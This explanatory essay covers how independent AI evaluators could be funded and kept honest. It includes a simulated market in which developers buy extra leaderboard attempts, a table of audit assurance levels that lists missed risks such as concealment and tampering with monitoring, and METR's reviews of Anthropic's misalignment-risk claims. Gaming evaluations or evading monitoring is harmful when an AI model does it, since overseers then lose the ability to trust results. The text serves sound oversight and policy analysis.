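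### Separating the payer from the AI evaluator

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar system for AI. The law would make companies pay into a common fund on a sliding scale. An independent administrator would choose each company's evaluator from those that had submitted suitable test plans. The company could object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest or the wrong qualifications, but it couldn't choose one that it expected to be more lenient.

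The evaluator would be paid for completing agreed stages of the work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults. It could not sell the company advice on fixing any faults it found. It could report that it lacked the evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company could not pass by withholding information.

Kalkar and colleagues have an answer to Lucas's worry about fixed fees. A separate body would review samples of each evaluator's work, and the results would affect who got future assignments. Such reviews should be easier for AI than for bonds because AI tests are quick to repeat, and the fund would set aside money to repeat them.

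Parts of this system already exist outside AI. Drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's review of their products since 1992, and public companies in the United States fund the body that oversees their auditors. But AI lacks most of the institutions the plan needs, including the administrator. California passed a law in September 2026 to approve independent AI evaluators, but it does not require anyone to use them. Illinois will require large developers to have annual audits of catastrophic risk from 2028.

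*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) discusses other possible payers, including insurers. An insurer that covers mistakes by an X-ray system loses money if the system's accuracy has been exaggerated, so it has good reason to want an honest audit. The paper doesn't recommend any one system of payment because there is little evidence about which works. Some of the people behind both papers work for organisations that evaluate AI, which could gain business if governments followed their advice.

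### A simulation of an evaluator that sells to developers

Dave and colleagues also used their simulated market to study what they call evaluator capture. In one version, developers could pay to submit up to ten entries per round, keep the best score, and get early information about how new tests would be scored. In a similar real case, Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard before it released Llama 4.

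Part of the best score is luck, as in the earlier example of a developer testing 20 versions. If the scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of σ, Dave and colleagues put the average gain from choosing the best of N at about

σ × √(2 × ln N)

For ten entries this is 2.1σ. It is a rough upper limit, and the exact figure for independent, normally distributed scores is about 1.5σ.

In the simulation, language models made decisions for the developers, investors and regulator, while customers followed fixed rules. The researchers ran two pairs of 40-round simulations, each with one run that included the paid services and one that did not. Paid services widened the average gap between scores and customer satisfaction by 0.011 in one pair and 0.008 in the other. Both increases are small relative to the developers' skills, most of which started between 0.25 and 0.55.

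The effect on competition was unclear. The market became less concentrated in both pairs, but in 30 runs where simple rules replaced the language models, it became slightly more concentrated on average. Neither result is statistically reliable.

The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The researchers assumed that scores came out without delay, which made the effect as large as possible, and they set the value of early information high enough for the effect of that information to show. They also left out the evaluator's reputation, so customers could not learn to distrust its scores. The model shows how selling extra attempts could mislead customers, but it can't show how often this happens or whether reputation would prevent it.

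### How much an audit can establish

Two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for companies that build the most capable models. The level describes how sure the auditor is of its findings, and a top-level audit could still find that the company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
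|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Versions of one system, plus limited internal information | Differences between documents and practice, or any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Test logs, internal documents, staff and some of the system's inner workings | Hidden systems or sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | All models and company activities, with continuous monitoring | Collusion or tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
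| 4 | Continuous | All of that, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that existing audits had reached level 1 at best, and they recommended that level as a minimum. They wanted the leading companies to reach level 2 soon. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible, and the cost estimates are very uncertain.

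A level 1 auditor could write its own questions for a model and compare the model's stated confidence with how often its answers were correct. That would reveal gross overconfidence. But finding out whether the provider had published only its best test would usually take a level 2 audit, in which the auditor repeats some of the provider's tests and confirms that customers get the same model that was tested.

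### When a reviewer agrees with the conclusion but not the evidence

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several claims by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that its models pose little risk. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low.

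In October 2026 METR reviewed another claim, this one by Anthropic, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

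METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. Because the models keep improving, a conclusion based on their current limits may not hold for the next model, and one based on effective safeguards might last longer.

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public report, and these suggested that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied. An advantage of private access is that METR could tell readers this without revealing the examples, but readers can't check its interpretation. Brundage and colleagues point out that reviewers who depend on a company for access may also feel pressure to soften their criticism. METR published this criticism anyway, which is some evidence that it resisted any such pressure.

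### From an explanation to withdrawal from sale

If the only penalty is a ban, regulators may ignore all but the worst errors. Graded penalties let them act earlier, when the evidence is weaker. They could set the first two steps as Basel sets its monitoring and trigger levels, using results that an accurate forecaster would exceed by chance only 1% and 0.1% of the time.

Suppose an X-ray system marks 1,000 verdicts as 99% certain. If that figure is right, about ten verdicts will be wrong. Assuming the errors are independent, the chance of more than 18 errors is below 1%, and the chance of more than 21 is below 0.1%. A regulator could ask for an explanation above 18 errors and order a new test above 21. The overconfident system described earlier, with 100 errors, would far exceed both limits.

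These limits work poorly when there are few verdicts. With only 100, the first limit would be four errors, and a system that was wrong three times as often as it claimed would still pass about 80% of the time. The limits would also have to be looser if errors tended to occur together.

The AI Act already gives authorities powers at every step, although its accuracy requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

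| Step | Example for the X-ray system | Powers in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The provider explains the extra errors | Authorities can demand documents and, where necessary, test data |
| Retesting | An independent tester uses new X-rays | Authorities can evaluate a system they suspect of posing a risk |
| Restricted use | A doctor reads every image again, or the system reads only adults' X-rays | Authorities can order corrections or restrict sales, and deployers must suspend use if they have reason to think the system is dangerous |
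| Withdrawal | The provider stops selling the system and recalls existing copies | Authorities can order withdrawal or recall |

The Act sets no numerical thresholds for moving a case from one step to the next. Authorities act when a system breaks the rules or poses a risk. If a system's accuracy falls from 90% to 87%, its provider can argue that this is still "appropriate". A provider whose confidence scores are wrong can argue that it never had to calibrate them. Fixed limits would make the authorities' response more predictable, although regulators would need different limits for different uses.

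Evaluators should face consequences too. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, an evaluator that made minor errors would get a deadline to correct them. One that reached unsupported conclusions would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. One with serious or repeated failures would be barred from new work and could lose its licence.

### Official pass marks and the burden on small firms

An official pass mark could make deployers less careful. A hospital might stop checking its own results once a system had passed, just as investors relied on AAA grades without examining the mortgages. A pass could even become something companies buy for its own sake, like the regulatory licence that Partnoy described. Companies also have reason to exaggerate a good result. Raji and colleagues report that the face-recognition company Clearview AI cited a civil liberties group's test method to advertise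 perfect accuracy, while it faced legal action over how it had collected people's photographs.

Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to a particular version and use of a system, so a new version would need another review. Authorities could also publish the full results alongside the pass mark and require hospitals to keep checking a sample of their own cases. A small clinic may see too few cancers to learn much from its own records, so an official minimum would serve it better than the provider's claims.

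Heavy duties could also help large companies by driving out small ones. A $300,000 audit would cost 10% of annual revenue for a firm that brings in $3 million, but only 0.01% for one that brings in $3 billion. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some start-ups might abandon a product if they had to pay for even a basic audit. Large firms can also afford specialists to deal with regulators, and they can collect results from more customers.

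But a newcomer has the most to gain from a trusted test, because it has no reputation or track record to show customers. A shared public test would let it show how its system compares with those of larger rivals without paying for a separate audit. Regulators can charge small firms less for that test, as the sliding scale would, but they have less reason to accept weaker evidence, because a missed cancer does the same harm whatever the size of the company that sold the system.
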